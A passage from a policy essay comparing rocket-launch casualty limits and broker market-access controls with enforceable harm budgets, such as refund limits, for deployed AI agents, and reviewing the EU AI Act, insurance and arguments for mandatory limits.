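expected casualties = Σ (probability of an outcome × casualties if it happens)

A launch with a 1% chance of a failure that would cause 0.01 casualties on average is at the limit. The regulations set separate limits for people in aircraft and for workers at neighbouring launch sites. They also cap the risk to any one member of the public at one in a million per launch.

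No instrument can measure expected casualties during a rocket flight, so an operator that relies on aborting dangerous flights calculates beforehand the limits on how far the rocket can deviate without making the risk too high. If the rocket crosses a limit, a safety system must abort the flight. The limits have to allow for the delay before the abort takes effect. The system must also abort if tracking data becomes invalid and further flight could cross a limit.

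This procedure turns an expected value, which a monitor cannot enforce, into limits on events the monitor can observe. The shop could likewise use an estimate of average harm to set daily limits on refunds and emails. It could enforce those limits, but they would be only as good as the estimate.

A low expected total can still include a small chance of a disaster, so the regulations add a separate requirement for high-consequence events. The operator must either have a way to abort the flight, show that the vehicle is reliable enough, or keep expected casualties to no more than 1 × 10⁻³ for any foreseeable failure, if it occurs. The operator must also appoint a mission director to give final approval and a safety official with direct access to the director.

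The limit has changed over time, but it is still measured in expected casualties. One old version in the *Code of Federal Regulations (alpha)* allowed 30 × 10⁻⁶ expected casualties from debris and set separate limits for other hazards. A version in LegalFix's *Section 417.107* has a single limit of 1 × 10⁻⁴ for the total, as the current regulations do. The US aviation regulator, the FAA (2026), licenses all launches under the current regulations, which replaced four older sets.

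### A unit, a point of control and a responsible party

Both sets of rules depend on a unit of measurement, a point of control and a responsible party. The shop has all three for only some of its agent's effects.

| | Broker's orders | Rocket launch | Shop's agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | Dollars of exposure | Expected casualties | Dollars for refunds, but no agreed unit for leaked data |
| Who sets the number | The broker, which must justify it | The regulator | The shop |
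| Point of control | The broker's system, just before an order reaches the market | A system that can abort the flight | The gateway and refund program |
| Responsible party | The broker, whose chief executive certifies the controls | The operator, whose mission director approves the launch | Whoever the shop appoints |

The market access rule is probably the better model for AI agents. Deployments vary too much for one numerical limit to suit them all, and there are far too many for a regulator to approve each one the way regulators approve launches. A regulator could instead require each operator to choose limits, justify them and prove that they work.

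The point of control is harder to copy for AI agents because orders reach an exchange through a limited group of brokers, while an agent can act through many unrelated services. The operator is the natural party to hold responsible because it chooses the agent's tools and credentials. It should remain responsible even if it buys the agent from a supplier, as a broker does when it uses another company's software.

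### What current AI rules require

The EU AI Act does not require a numerical budget for each deployment. Its most relevant duties apply to high-risk systems. Article 9 requires providers to identify and reduce risks, and to test their systems against metrics and thresholds they define in advance. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee a system and stop it. A provider could use a budget to help meet these duties.

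These duties have not yet taken effect. An amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems used in areas such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Systems already in use on those dates are generally exempt unless their design later changes significantly. Organisations that deploy high-risk systems must also ensure that the people overseeing those systems are competent, according to Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

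Technical standards may eventually make the duties more specific. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) notes that the postponement gives the EU's standards committee time to publish the standards. A company that follows them will be legally presumed to comply with the corresponding duties.

A customer-service agent that only answers tickets and issues refunds is not on the Act's high-risk list. If the shop operates in the EU, customers must be told they are dealing with an AI system, a duty that has applied since 2 August 2026. The Act would not limit how much the agent refunds. If the shop used another agent to screen job applicants, the high-risk duties could apply to that agent.

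In the United States, AI companies made commitments on auditors and internal controls in September 2026. These are voluntary, so they create no legal duty to set a budget. Official guidance on agents can recommend a budget but cannot by itself require one.

A private contract can make a budget binding. For example, an insurer could cover a company only if it enforces a refund limit. With the shop's limit of $2,500 a day, a fault that lasts ten days costs at most $25,000 in refunds, which is easier to insure than a loss with no maximum. The insurer might also ask for test results and a copy of the ledger before it pays a claim. But these terms bind only companies that buy such a policy.

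The maximum payout in an insurance policy is not a budget for the agent. If the policy covers $100,000 and the agent causes a $250,000 loss, the shop bears the other $150,000.

### Whether budgets should be mandatory

The main argument for mandatory budgets is that operators do not bear all the harm their systems cause. Knight's unwanted trades made up more than half of the trading in 37 stocks whose prices moved by over 10%, and some other traders got worse prices as a result. An operator that considers only its own losses may set its limits too high.

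Companies may also wait for a large loss before they fix a general problem. In October 2011, Knight lost nearly $7.5 million when a trading desk accidentally used test data in the live market. Knight improved the controls on that system but did not check whether its other systems could send erroneous orders. Khan's catalogue of overruns suggests a similar pattern in agent software.

But Knight was already under a mandatory rule when it suffered the much larger loss in 2012, so a legal duty to have a budget is not enough. Operators also need to show that the limit stops the system, and the tests have to include faults the designers did not expect.

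One objection is that any number in a law would be arbitrary, since a refund limit that suits the shop would be useless to a bank. The market access rule avoids this by letting each firm choose its own limit, but a firm can then choose one so high that it protects nobody. FINRA's *Market Access Rule* lists unreasonable capital thresholds among the failures FINRA has found. A regulator could require operators to show that they can pay for the largest loss their limits allow. That would work for refunds, but not for harms that money may not repair, such as leaked personal data.

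Operators could also get around a limit by splitting their deployments. If the law capped refunds at $2,500 a day per deployment, a company could divide one agent into ten deployments and refund $25,000 a day. The limit would have to cover the company's total, including refunds by subsidiaries it controls. Brokers' thresholds similarly apply to totals, and brokers have to coordinate separate control systems. By contrast, the limit on expected casualties applies to each launch, so it does not restrict the total risk from many launches.

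A budget could make a system much less useful, as the blocked orders in the simulation of purchasing agents suggest. A fixed legal limit would make it hard to respond to a genuine surge in demand. The market access rule is more flexible, because a broker can adjust its customers' limits during the day as long as only the broker controls those limits.

Stopping a system can also be more dangerous than letting it continue. The launch regulations require operators to design their flight limits to avoid aborts that would endanger the public more than continuing the flight. A mandatory budget for AI agents would need a similar exception, so that a limit on emails could not stop the shop from warning 10,000 customers about a dangerous product.
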